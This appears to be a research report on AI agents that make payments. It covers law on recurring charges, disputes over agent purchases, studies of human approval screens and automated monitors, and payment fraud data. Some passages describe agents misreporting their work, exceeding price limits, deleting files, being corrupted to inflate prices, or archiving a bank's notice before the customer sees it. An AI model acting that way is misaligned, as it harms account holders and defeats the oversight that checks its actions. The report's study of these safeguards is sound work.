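The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act is one of the two federal laws that matter most for subscriptions. It applies when an online seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges, as when a free trial becomes a paid plan. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

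Regulation E also requires the consumer to authorise recurring debits from a bank account in writing, though an electronic signature or similar authentication is enough. If a payment will differ from the previous one or from the authorised amount, the consumer is entitled to written notice of the amount and date at least ten days ahead. The consumer can agree to receive notice only when a payment falls outside a stated range. These rules cover debit cards and bank accounts but not credit cards.

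Neither law requires the seller to ask again before each renewal at the same price, although some states require reminders. Neither law addresses whether a seller has disclosed its terms to a customer when only the agent has read them. A seller could argue that the agent's knowledge counts as the customer's, but a court might find that an agent's click isn't the customer's express informed consent. A charge summary showing the $120 annual price, the renewal date and how to cancel would protect both the seller and the customer.

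### India's gate for renewals

Rules from India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, cover each recurring debit as well as the customer's initial permission. The customer must pass an additional factor of authentication, such as a one-time code on top of the card details, to set up or change the permission. The customer can allow a fixed amount or set a maximum for charges that vary.

At least 24 hours before each debit, the bank that issued the card must notify the customer of the merchant, the amount, the date and the reason for the charge. The customer can then refuse that payment or cancel the whole permission.

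In 2022 the Reserve Bank of India set the general limit for recurring debits without an additional authentication factor at ₹15,000. In December 2023 it raised the limit to ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills. A recurring debit above the limit fails unless the customer authenticates it.

The effect of not responding therefore depends on the amount. A customer who ignores the notice for a $120 streaming plan, which is below the ₹15,000 limit, will pay for another year. If a customer ignores a request to approve a ₹20,000 software renewal, the payment won't go through and they may lose the service. Insurance has a higher limit, so a policy is less likely to lapse this way.

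This system handles renewals better than a single approval that never expires, and the notice comes from the bank instead of the merchant or the agent. But an agent that manages the customer's e-mail could archive the notice before the customer reads it, or use an e-mailed code itself. A bank that wants a person to see the notice should send it through its own app.

### The wrong shoes for the right price

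Suppose the account holder asks for trail shoes and approves a $131 payment, but the agent orders road shoes for $131 from the same shop.

In Europe, the authentication code matches the amount and payee, so the bank has little reason to treat the payment as unauthorised. The account holder's best remedy is usually consumer law, which gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, though they may have to pay return postage.

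An American who paid by debit card is in a similar position with the bank, but usually has no general right to return goods bought online and depends on the shop's policy. Someone who paid by credit card could try to dispute the charge by arguing that the goods didn't arrive as agreed. That argument is weak if the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered, though the shop may still lose the chargeback. Any claim that the agent ignored its instructions should be against the agent's provider, whose terms may try to exclude liability, as Link's statement on responsibility does for the wallet.

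### A higher price than the approved one

Now suppose that the account holder approves $131, but the price rises and the agent pays $160 without asking again.

European law is clearer, because a code for $131 can't lawfully authorise $160. A bank that accepted it would probably owe a refund, though it is less clear whether that means the full $160 or only the extra $29. If the bank used an exemption, there may be no code to compare. Liability then depends on whether the account holder consented to the payment through the agent, and no settled rule covers an agent that exceeds its limit. If the payment was unauthorised, the current directive protects a customer whose bank didn't ask for strong authentication, unless the customer acted fraudulently.

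In the United States, an account holder who gave the agent a debit card number would probably bear the whole $160 under Goodwin's reading of Regulation E. With a credit card, the shop could rely on apparent authority if it could not have known about the $131 limit. The claim against the agent's provider is stronger than in the first dispute, because a price limit is much less open to interpretation than a description of shoes.

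The result of either dispute may depend on which records survive.

| Evidence kept | Wrong shoes for $131 | $160 paid after approval of $131 |
|---|---|---|
| Card statement only | Doesn't show which shoes anyone wanted | Doesn't show that there was a limit |
| Agent's log | May show the instruction and the mistake, but the provider controls it | May show that the agent knew the limit |
| Charge summary and the user's answer | If it named trail shoes, it supports a claim against the provider; if it named road shoes, the user approved the error | Shows the limit the user agreed to |
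| Order signed by the shop | Shows whether the shop sent what the agent ordered | Shows whether the shop charged more than its own order |
| User's signature on that exact order | Shows that the user approved those shoes, even if they didn't read the screen | Shows that somebody accepted an approval for a different total |

Better evidence can help or hurt the account holder. A signed approval that lists road shoes greatly weakens the account holder's claim, but the account holder can still argue if the approval shows only a price. In the second dispute, the same kind of record helps the account holder because it proves the limit.

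Goodwin advises providers to record what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. It warns that a voice prompt or a ticked box isn't enough. Pinsent Masons recommends timestamped logs of the agent's inputs, outputs and payment instructions. Since the company defending a claim will often hold these records, the account holder should get a copy of the charge summary at the moment of approval.

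## Experiments on whether people catch a bad request

Experiments on how often people catch a bad request have found rates from under 10% to almost 80%. None of them tested people approving real payments by their own agent. The closest evidence comes from people reviewing an agent's coding commands, office tasks and web browsing, and from bank customers checking transfers.

### One dangerous command among many

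Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. It can ask the user before it runs a command, or work in "auto mode", where an automated check blocks risky commands and allows the rest.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

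The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). With so many testers, chance would move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. Putting every command through both checks would have raised the catch rate only from auto mode's 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have been a poor backup, because they refused just 5% of the commands that auto mode missed.

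The experiment also gives the most direct evidence of approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late or whether the timing was random. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

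Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Someone whose agent makes 25 purchases a month wouldn't see 50 prompts in one sitting. They could still develop the habit of approving over several months, but the experiment was too short to test that.

The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to payments, because the testers had nothing of their own at stake and "Pay $2,000 to a new account" is easier to understand than many coding commands. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. A check can catch every bad command by blocking everything, and Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the experiment.

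The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests wear people out. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed and asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such check could catch a routine-looking command that downloads a malicious package. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense only if people check much more carefully when they know a mistake would be serious.

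### Four approval screens

A better screen might help people catch more bad requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four designs on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per design. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. The 960 decisions covered e-mail and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

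Some bad requests were obviously wrong, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Others looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what had happened earlier. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the full invoice records and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the contents violate the user's instruction.

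The first screen showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice records. The reviewer still had to decide whether that broke the instruction.

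| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median decision time | Comprehension questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 57.1% |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 67.9% |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 76.7% |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which supports including the payee, the terms and the user's own words in the charge summary. However, people took about twice as long to decide and reported a heavier workload.

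The benefit of the last step, from the log to the stated consequence, is uncertain. People approved 39 of 120 bad requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the stated consequence, a difference of ten decisions. Different people used the two screens, and one careless person could account for six bad approvals. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the stated consequence reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

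Zero is inside that range, so the stated consequence may have made no difference. A rough calculation from the interval gives about a 90% chance that it helped. If the estimate stayed the same, the study would have needed a little over twice as many people to exclude zero. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

Refusals of good requests matter too. In the earlier example, with a 0.5% chance of error and a $400 loss, moving from the short prompt to the stated consequence would prevent another $0.62 of loss per request and take another 17 seconds, worth $0.14. But people would also refuse another 5.8% of good requests. If each mistaken refusal cost more than about $8, perhaps because a sale ended, the change would do more harm than good. Half the volunteers' requests were bad, which gave them reason to be suspicious, so ordinary users would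 probably refuse fewer good ones.

Stating the consequence didn't help people catch violations that depended on several linked steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests when shown the consequence, the same number as when shown the log. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of events.

### Testing the monitor behind the screen

In the experiment with volunteers, the stated consequences were always correct, but a real wallet would need software to work them out. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that never reads the agent's own account of its work. It records what the agent does, tracks which data went into each file, and compares the result with the user's instruction.

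The experiment used agents built on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When the monitor couldn't block anything, the agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack. When it could, the figures fell to 6 and 7, but the agents also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 instead of 104 out of 120 for one model and 106 instead of 110 for the other.

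A separate set of 240 prepared cases tested detection alone. The monitor identified 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 good requests. When it could not compare requests with the user's own instruction, it caught 37.5% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86.2%, and false alarms rose to 15.

Missing records were a serious problem. When the monitor had records of only part of what the agent did, it caught 63.8% of those violations. Blocking every uncertain case then reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. A wallet that has no access to the agent's order, such as Link, would often have incomplete records too.

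### Bank customers checking altered transfers

Researchers were testing whether people notice altered payments long before AI agents could shop. Many banks send a one-time code to the customer's phone or code generator, along with the details of the transfer. If malicious software changes the transfer on the computer, the customer can spot the change on the other device. An approval gate for agents works in much the same way.

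In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008), participants used a simulated online bank and copied a code from a text message to authorise each transfer. In some transfers, the account number in the message differed from the one they meant to pay. According to the university's announcement, *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), 21% of these attacks succeeded when five or more digits had changed, compared with 61% when only one digit had changed.

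The announcement doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise those figures are. The 79% is probably more relevant to real fraud, because a thief needs an account they control, and its number will rarely differ from the contractor's by only one digit. But a person who checks only the last four digits could still miss a larger change.

Later experiments in Germany were less encouraging. When researchers changed a transfer in the background, 65% of participants didn't compare the account number in the text message or on the code generator with the one they were supposed to pay, and 70% didn't check the amount (TU Berlin, 2017). The project's summary, *Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch, 2017), gives a lower figure of 28% for people who used a code without checking the amount or account number. That figure appears among the results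 on phishing and malicious software and may come from a different test.

Haupert and Gabert's *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (2019) describes the experiment that most resembles a transfer made by an agent. They asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the same kind of authentication they used with their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the recipient's account number and also showed the false details on the confirmation page.

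Most participants didn't verify the transfers at all. Many others compared the account number on the device with the confirmation page instead of the invoice, and the numbers matched because both places showed the false one. An agent under an attacker's control could cause the same mistake by putting the fraudster's account number in the chat. A trusted display that shows the real payment can't help a person who compares it with the agent's message. The approver needs to check it against an independent source, such as the bank's payment history.

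Making transaction details harder to ignore may help. Alhanahnah and Chadwick tested a prototype USB device that used both speech and a display. Users were less likely to accept subtly altered transactions with it than with display-only devices.

Germany's consumer federation, vzbv (2024), put payment fraud scenarios to consumers. Only 16% of those who had fallen for the fraud recognised it from the provider's warning message, and some took the message as confirmation that they had done the right thing.

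### Supervising an agent while it works

Approvers may also watch an agent choose a product before it asks to pay. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects people from dark patterns, page designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others by watching recordings, which they could pause or skip to object.

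Supervision helped with some designs. Of the people working alone, 33% avoided a harmful preselected option, compared with 80% of those working with the agent. For confusingly worded questions, the share rose from 45% to 82%. Avoidance rose for ten of the sixteen designs and fell for two, and everyone avoided the other four in both conditions. But only about eleven people tried each design in each condition, so small differences mean little.

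Those gains don't show that people inspected the pages well. Operator could avoid some traps without help, and participants often escaped others by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed the alternatives.

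Participants almost always examined the action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, which is encouraging for approval gates. They were also reluctant to hand over decisions about money. But each person supervised only eight tasks, too few to show whether they would stay this attentive.

People did much worse when an outsider had corrupted the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use a corrupted agent for everyday and professional tasks. In one task, the agent inflated the price of a travel option to favour a competitor. With a notice at the start warning that the agent might be wrong, 8.6% of participants later said they had, or might have, noticed something unusual. The figure rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted suspicious answers.

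These figures include people who were merely unsure, and only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack. They also measure what people remembered afterwards rather than whether they refused a request. The group sizes are unclear, because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 but their results list 183, 60 and 60. If the last two groups had 60 people each, the difference between the reminder and the alert would be three people.

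Technical knowledge didn't reliably protect people. Participants with advanced technical expertise noticed slightly less than others in Li and colleagues' experiment, while customers with a technical background did better in Haupert and Gabert's bank test. A wallet therefore shouldn't weaken its checks for customers who work in technology.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Approvers may be confident without good reason. Before their tasks, about 75% of the participants in Li and colleagues' experiment felt confident that they could spot problems with AI.

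Better displays can make people more confident without helping them catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, with 12 people in each. In the last study, each person judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. Some answers came with the ordinary record of the agent's steps, and others with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

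When people found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display, but rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. When people missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

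The new display put a tick beside each requirement the agent believed it had met, even when the agent was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. A charge summary that put a tick beside the agent's claim to have found the right shoes could do the same.

During a food order in the first study, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. A summary taken from the merchant's order would have shown that an item was missing.

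*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among 36 people overseeing agents. Participants ran tests and inspected the results but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably. Wallet providers therefore shouldn't judge an approval screen by asking customers whether they feel in control.

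### Why the catch rates differ so much

Across the experiments, many people approved bad requests even when the evidence was on the screen. The proportion varied, largely because participants had different tasks.

| Experiment | What people were doing | What was wrong | Share who caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Completing tasks with an agent | An outsider had corrupted the agent | 8.6% to 25% noticed something |
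| Anthropic | Coding, with one dangerous prompt per session | A dangerous command | 13.6% |
| AlZomai and colleagues | Making transfers at a simulated bank | One digit, or at least five, in the account number | 39% or 79% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Judging answers, half of them wrong | A wrong answer | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Reviewing requests, half of them bad | An action that broke an instruction | 45.0% to 75.8% |

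People did better when checking was their main job. In the coding study, an approval prompt interrupted the work the testers thought mattered. An account holder who answers a payment request while cooking is in a similar position.

How often bad requests appear also affects how likely people are to catch one. Suppose an approver refuses a request when their suspicion passes a threshold. Someone who expects half the requests to be bad will set a low threshold. After hundreds of good requests, the same person may set a higher one and miss more bad requests, even if they are just as able to tell good from bad.

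Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, can estimate the size of this effect. It assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for good requests and another, further along the scale, for bad ones. If both curves have the same spread, the distance between them is:

**d = z(share of bad requests refused) − z(share of good requests refused)**

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. The short prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment gives a d of 1.26, and the stated consequence gives 1.77. Keeping d fixed and raising the threshold produces these catch rates:

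| Screen | Catch rate in the experiment | If people refused 3% of good requests | If people refused 1% of good requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 45% | 27% | 14% |
| Exact details | 57% | 33% | 19% |
| Full log | 68% | 39% | 24% |
| Stated consequence | 76% | 46% | 29% |

The 14% in the last column is close to the coding testers' result, though that may be a coincidence, since the tasks were so different. The model also leaves out fatigue and differences in people's ability. But it shows why wallet users can't be expected to catch three-quarters of bad requests just because people using an approval screen did so in an experiment where half the requests were bad.

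Better screens still catch more at every threshold. Even so, a 46% catch rate barely exceeds the 45% needed, in the earlier comparison with budgets, to justify asking about every payment. In ordinary use, developers refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so the middle column may be more realistic than the experiment.

### The missing experiment on payments

The most useful new experiment would test whether people catch more bad payments when their agent asks less often. The choice between setting budgets and approving every purchase depends on the answer, and the coding study gives only indirect evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents in which the method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on their ability to correct them, and the same may be true of payments.

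Researchers could give people money for their own shopping and let them keep whatever they don't spend. Participants would use an agent for three months and approve purchases on their own phones with a fingerprint. The agent would ask half of them to approve every payment and the other half to approve only large payments, payments to new payees and new subscriptions. Within each half, some people would see a short prompt and others a full charge summary.

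Everyone would agree in advance to a test at an unknown time. The researchers would then send each person one bad request, of a kind that both halves have to approve, and stop the payment if the person approved it. Some requests would change the payee, others the amount or the item. The researchers would also count the good purchases that people refused.

The experiment would need about 160 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 650 in total, to detect a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 45% at the usual standards of statistical significance and power. The coding study used more people than that. If the catch rate didn't rise when people received fewer requests, budgets would still save time and cap losses, but wallets would have to rely much more on automated checks for large payments.

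## Records from systems in use, and surveys

The people in those experiments had little to lose. Developers who let an agent change their own code, and bank customers who send their own money, have much more at stake, so records of what they do are a useful check. The drawback is that these people choose their own kind of approval, or their bank chooses it for them, and people with different kinds of approval usually differ in other ways too.

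### What developers approve and reject

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. If 0.5% of the requests were bad, a perfect approver would approve the other 99.5%. These users refused 3%, so if 0.5% were bad, at least five in six refusals would have stopped a harmless command. An approval rate mostly reflects how many requests are good. Measuring how many bad requests people catch requires planting some, as in the experiment with 1,053 testers.

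The 39% suggests that Claude Code's users don't approve everything by reflex, but it isn't a catch rate either, because a user can reject a harmless plan if they prefer a different approach. Unlike a command, which covers one small step, a plan covers a whole task. For payments, a monthly grocery budget that names the shops and the limit is more like a plan, and people may read it more carefully than their twentieth purchase request.

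Anthropic found that 62% of users had, at least once, either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change or delete files. The share of interactive sessions that start in the bypass mode, 25%, is a better measure of habit.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything that runs through a programming language such as Python. These permissions are nearly the same in practice, since a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can.

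A wallet with an "always allow this shop" button could have the same problem. A rule for a marketplace with thousands of sellers looks as narrow on the screen as a rule for a shoe shop, but it lets the agent buy almost anything from almost anyone.

While auto mode, Anthropic's automatic review, is on, it ignores these very broad rules. It returns to prompting the user if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so some of the remaining prompts appear when something unusual is happening. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

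### Harm in sessions that people approved

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

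These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all 63, the rate is 2.4%. The two modes would be equally harmful, but auto mode would look much safer because more harmless sessions were flagged. Flagging could also hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the share of all sessions they represent.

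The users weren't comparable either. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people using it had chosen it. Developers who work on live systems, where a mistake can delete a customer database, may prefer to approve each command. The comparison included only accounts that had agreed to share their data, which leaves out users who are more protective of it.

Using a model as the grader adds other problems. Random errors at the same rate in both groups would make the ratio between them look smaller. Shared errors would be worse. Auto mode also relies on a model to recognise harm, so the grader might miss the same harmful actions, and the 2.4% would then be too low. It is also hard to judge whether a user asked for the damage when they clicked "yes" to a command they didn't understand.

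The comparison is still useful as a warning about manual approval, because serious harm occurred in some sessions that had it. But it can't show how often a person read the dangerous request and agreed to it, because some users in the manual group may have written a rule that kept the request from appearing.

### When agents misused files

Public complaints give more detail about how review fails. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. Among these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

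Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports (36%). In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt told the user too little. Six reports were in both groups. In about three-quarters of the 105, a clearer prompt couldn't have helped by itself, because the user wasn't seeing prompts. One developer turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

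The uninformative prompts resemble poor charge summaries. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show the approver what the file will do. "Pay $35 for a subscription" similarly leaves out the important part.

These reports can't show how often developers catch bad commands, because a developer who refuses one has no damage to post about. They also overrepresent people who know how to file a software report. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. The counts therefore depend partly on how an agent interpreted accounts that were often one-sided.

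Where the reports made it clear whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never noticed (percentages are rounded). Most of the unnoticed cases were security researchers' descriptions of silent thefts of passwords or keys. Unwanted payments may be harder to notice than a missing project, because a $12 monthly charge can look like any other line on a card statement. Among reports that covered recovery, 40% described losses that nobody could fully reverse.

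Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for approval less often and making more actions reversible. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts or discards them, and prompts the user in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. Card payments could work similarly if the shop waited an hour before taking the money and let the buyer cancel. An instant bank transfer has no such delay, so the user has to approve it before it is sent.

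### European fraud with and without a second factor

Banks have much larger records. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect fraud data from payment providers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* covers 2022 to 2024. Fraud totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, which was 17% more than in 2023 but still only about 0.002% of the money people and companies moved.

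| 2024 | Cards | Bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €1.3 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Fraud as a share of payments, by value | 0.033% | 0.001% |
| Share of electronic payments with strong authentication, by value | 64% | 77% |
| Fraud rate without strong authentication | Twice as high within the EEA | Lower |
| Share of fraud in which the fraudster tricked the payer, by value | About 9% online | 74% |
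| Share of losses that customers bore | 38% | About 85% |

For cards, the second factor appears to work well. Payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it when the shop's payment provider was in the EEA. When the provider was outside the EEA, the rate was three times as high by value and four times by number. More recent figures from Cyprus show a similar gap. In the first half of 2025, fraud made up 0.011% of the value of card payments with strong authentication and 0.037% for those without it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026).

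Among transfers, by contrast, those with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it, because banks authenticate the larger or riskier payments. About 70% of online transfers that skip authentication are payments through secure company systems, transfers between a customer's own accounts, or payments to a trusted payee. Few thieves can profit from moving money between a customer's own accounts, for example.

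The same selection affects cards, so "twice as high" doesn't mean that a second factor halves fraud. Providers exempt payments they consider safe, which should lower the fraud rate among exempted payments. Fraudsters may also look for payments that qualify for an exemption, which would raise it. If every payment needed a fingerprint, some of those fraudsters would give up, but others would switch to tricking the cardholder.

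The figures also combine online and in-person payments. Online card payments had a fraud rate of 0.091% in 2024, 13 times the rate for in-person payments. Most in-person card payments made without strong authentication are contactless, and fraud on those is rare. A fairer test would compare online payments of the same size, to the same kind of seller, with and without strong authentication, but the published tables don't allow that.

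They do separate online card payments by the reason for skipping authentication, and these are the routes an agent would use. The rates below are for the second half of 2024.

| Reason for skipping authentication online | Card fraud rate by value |
|---|---|
| Payee on the customer's trusted list | 0.02% |
| Provider judged the payment low-risk | 0.08% |
| Small amount | 0.11% |
| Merchant started the charge | 0.12% |
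| Recurring payment | 0.13% |

Payments that providers had judged low-risk had almost the same fraud rate as online card payments overall, so a "low-risk" label doesn't guarantee that a payment is safe. The risk checks may still have helped, because the rate might have been higher without them. Recurring payments had a higher fraud rate than average, which is a reason to be careful with renewals.

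The trusted list had the lowest fraud rate, which gives weak support to budgets limited to named shops. That rate was 0.19% in the second half of 2022 and fell by almost nine-tenths in two years, so it may depend on a small number of payments or on how providers classify them. For bank transfers, payments to trusted payees had a higher fraud rate than transfers in general. Having a familiar contractor on the list is therefore a poor reason to let an agent send $2,000 without asking.

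Location may matter too. Card fraud rates were 17 times as high for payments involving a provider outside the EEA as for domestic payments. An agent that searches worldwide for the lowest price could easily send its owner's money to riskier places than the owner would choose.

### Payers who approve the fraud themselves

Second factors don't stop fraudsters who persuade the account holder to approve a payment. This kind of deception accounted for 65% of transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The EBA (2025) says that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, but that additional approaches are needed when fraudsters manipulate payers.

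The 74% figure covers only successful fraud, so it doesn't measure how often second factors fail or what share of deceived customers ignored a clear warning. If authentication stops most thieves who have stolen a password, deception will make up most of the remaining fraud, even if the number of deceived people stays the same. But that number probably rose here, because total transfer fraud grew by 24% in the same year.

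The contractor's altered invoice is much closer to these deception cases than to a stolen card, because the account holder approves the payment with their own fingerprint.

The second factor can make it harder for customers to get their money back. Customers bore about 85% of transfer losses, and the EBA and ECB suggest that some providers may treat every authenticated payment as one the customer authorised. Austrian providers bore about 40% of transfer losses in 2024, while in most other countries customers bore more than 80%.

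None of these figures separates out payments by AI agents, because the fraud categories cover the type of payment and the method of fraud. Banks would need to label agents' payments before anyone could compare them with payments people make themselves.

### What the extra step costs

European regulators count fraud but not the purchases that customers abandon when a shop asks for a code. Failed code checks are also hard to interpret, because a failure may mean that the system stopped a thief or that a genuine customer didn't have their phone nearby.

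Based on the fraud figures, it would take few abandoned purchases to cancel the benefit. In Cyprus, authenticated card payments lost 26 cents less per €1,000 than the others. If the second factor caused that whole difference and a shop makes 10% profit on each sale, then €1,000 of sales earns €100 in profit, and losing 0.26% of those sales costs the shop 26 cents. The lost profit would therefore exceed the fraud prevented if the extra step drove away more than about one customer in 385.

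That calculation uses averages and treats an abandoned sale as lost for good, although a customer who comes back the next day costs the shop little. The shop also bears the loss of the sale, while the benefit of avoiding fraud may go to the cardholder or the bank. Still, the small margin helps to explain why providers use exemptions. In 2024, about 29% of online card payments without strong authentication went through because the provider considered them low-risk.

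Providers rarely use the low-risk exemption for transfers. The EBA and ECB think this may reflect caution, and the amounts support that, since the average fraudulent transfer was €2,155, compared with €76 for the average fraudulent card payment. Even a fairly annoying check can be worthwhile if it prevents a €2,155 fraud.

Usage figures also give some indication of how much approvals slow down people who use agents. Business customers who adopted Claude Code's auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (finished code changes submitted for review). But keen users may have adopted auto mode first and would have produced more anyway. Coding agents also ask for approval far more often than shopping agents do, so a person who approves five purchases a week would save much less time by stopping.

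Making checkout easier doesn't guarantee sales. Merchants complained that too few shoppers bought anything through Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, according to Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* (2026). The approval step may not have been the reason, because shoppers can also leave over the price, the choice of goods or a lack of interest.

### Token permissions that never end

On Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, a user who wants an app to trade a token for them usually signs a permission stating how much of that token the app's code may take. The standard permission has no expiry date, and apps have often asked for an unlimited amount so that the user doesn't have to sign and pay a network fee for every trade.

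The permission remains valid after the user stops using the app, and it covers tokens they buy in the future. If somebody finds a flaw in the app's code a year later, they may be able to take everything the permission covers without another signature from the user. Fraudulent websites request the permission directly, using a screen that looks like a routine step.

Cards are safer than blockchain transfers because an issuer can decline a suspicious charge, the card expires, and the customer can dispute a payment afterwards. A completed blockchain transfer normally has none of these protections, so cryptocurrency losses are a poor guide to how much an agent with a card could lose.

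The behaviour carries over much better. The developers who clicked "don't ask again" and the token owners who signed unlimited permissions both accepted a risk they couldn't see at the time to avoid a small interruption. A wallet can make the safer choice just as easy by pre-filling a limit and an end date. An agent with open-ended access to instant bank transfers would be closer to the cryptocurrency case and would need the limit more.

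### What people say they would let an agent buy

Survey respondents are much more interested in help with shopping than in letting an agent buy for them. Mastercard's report cites a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, which it credits to the consulting firm Accenture. Only 9% were open to "autonomous purchasing", in which the AI buys independently within guardrails the consumer sets.

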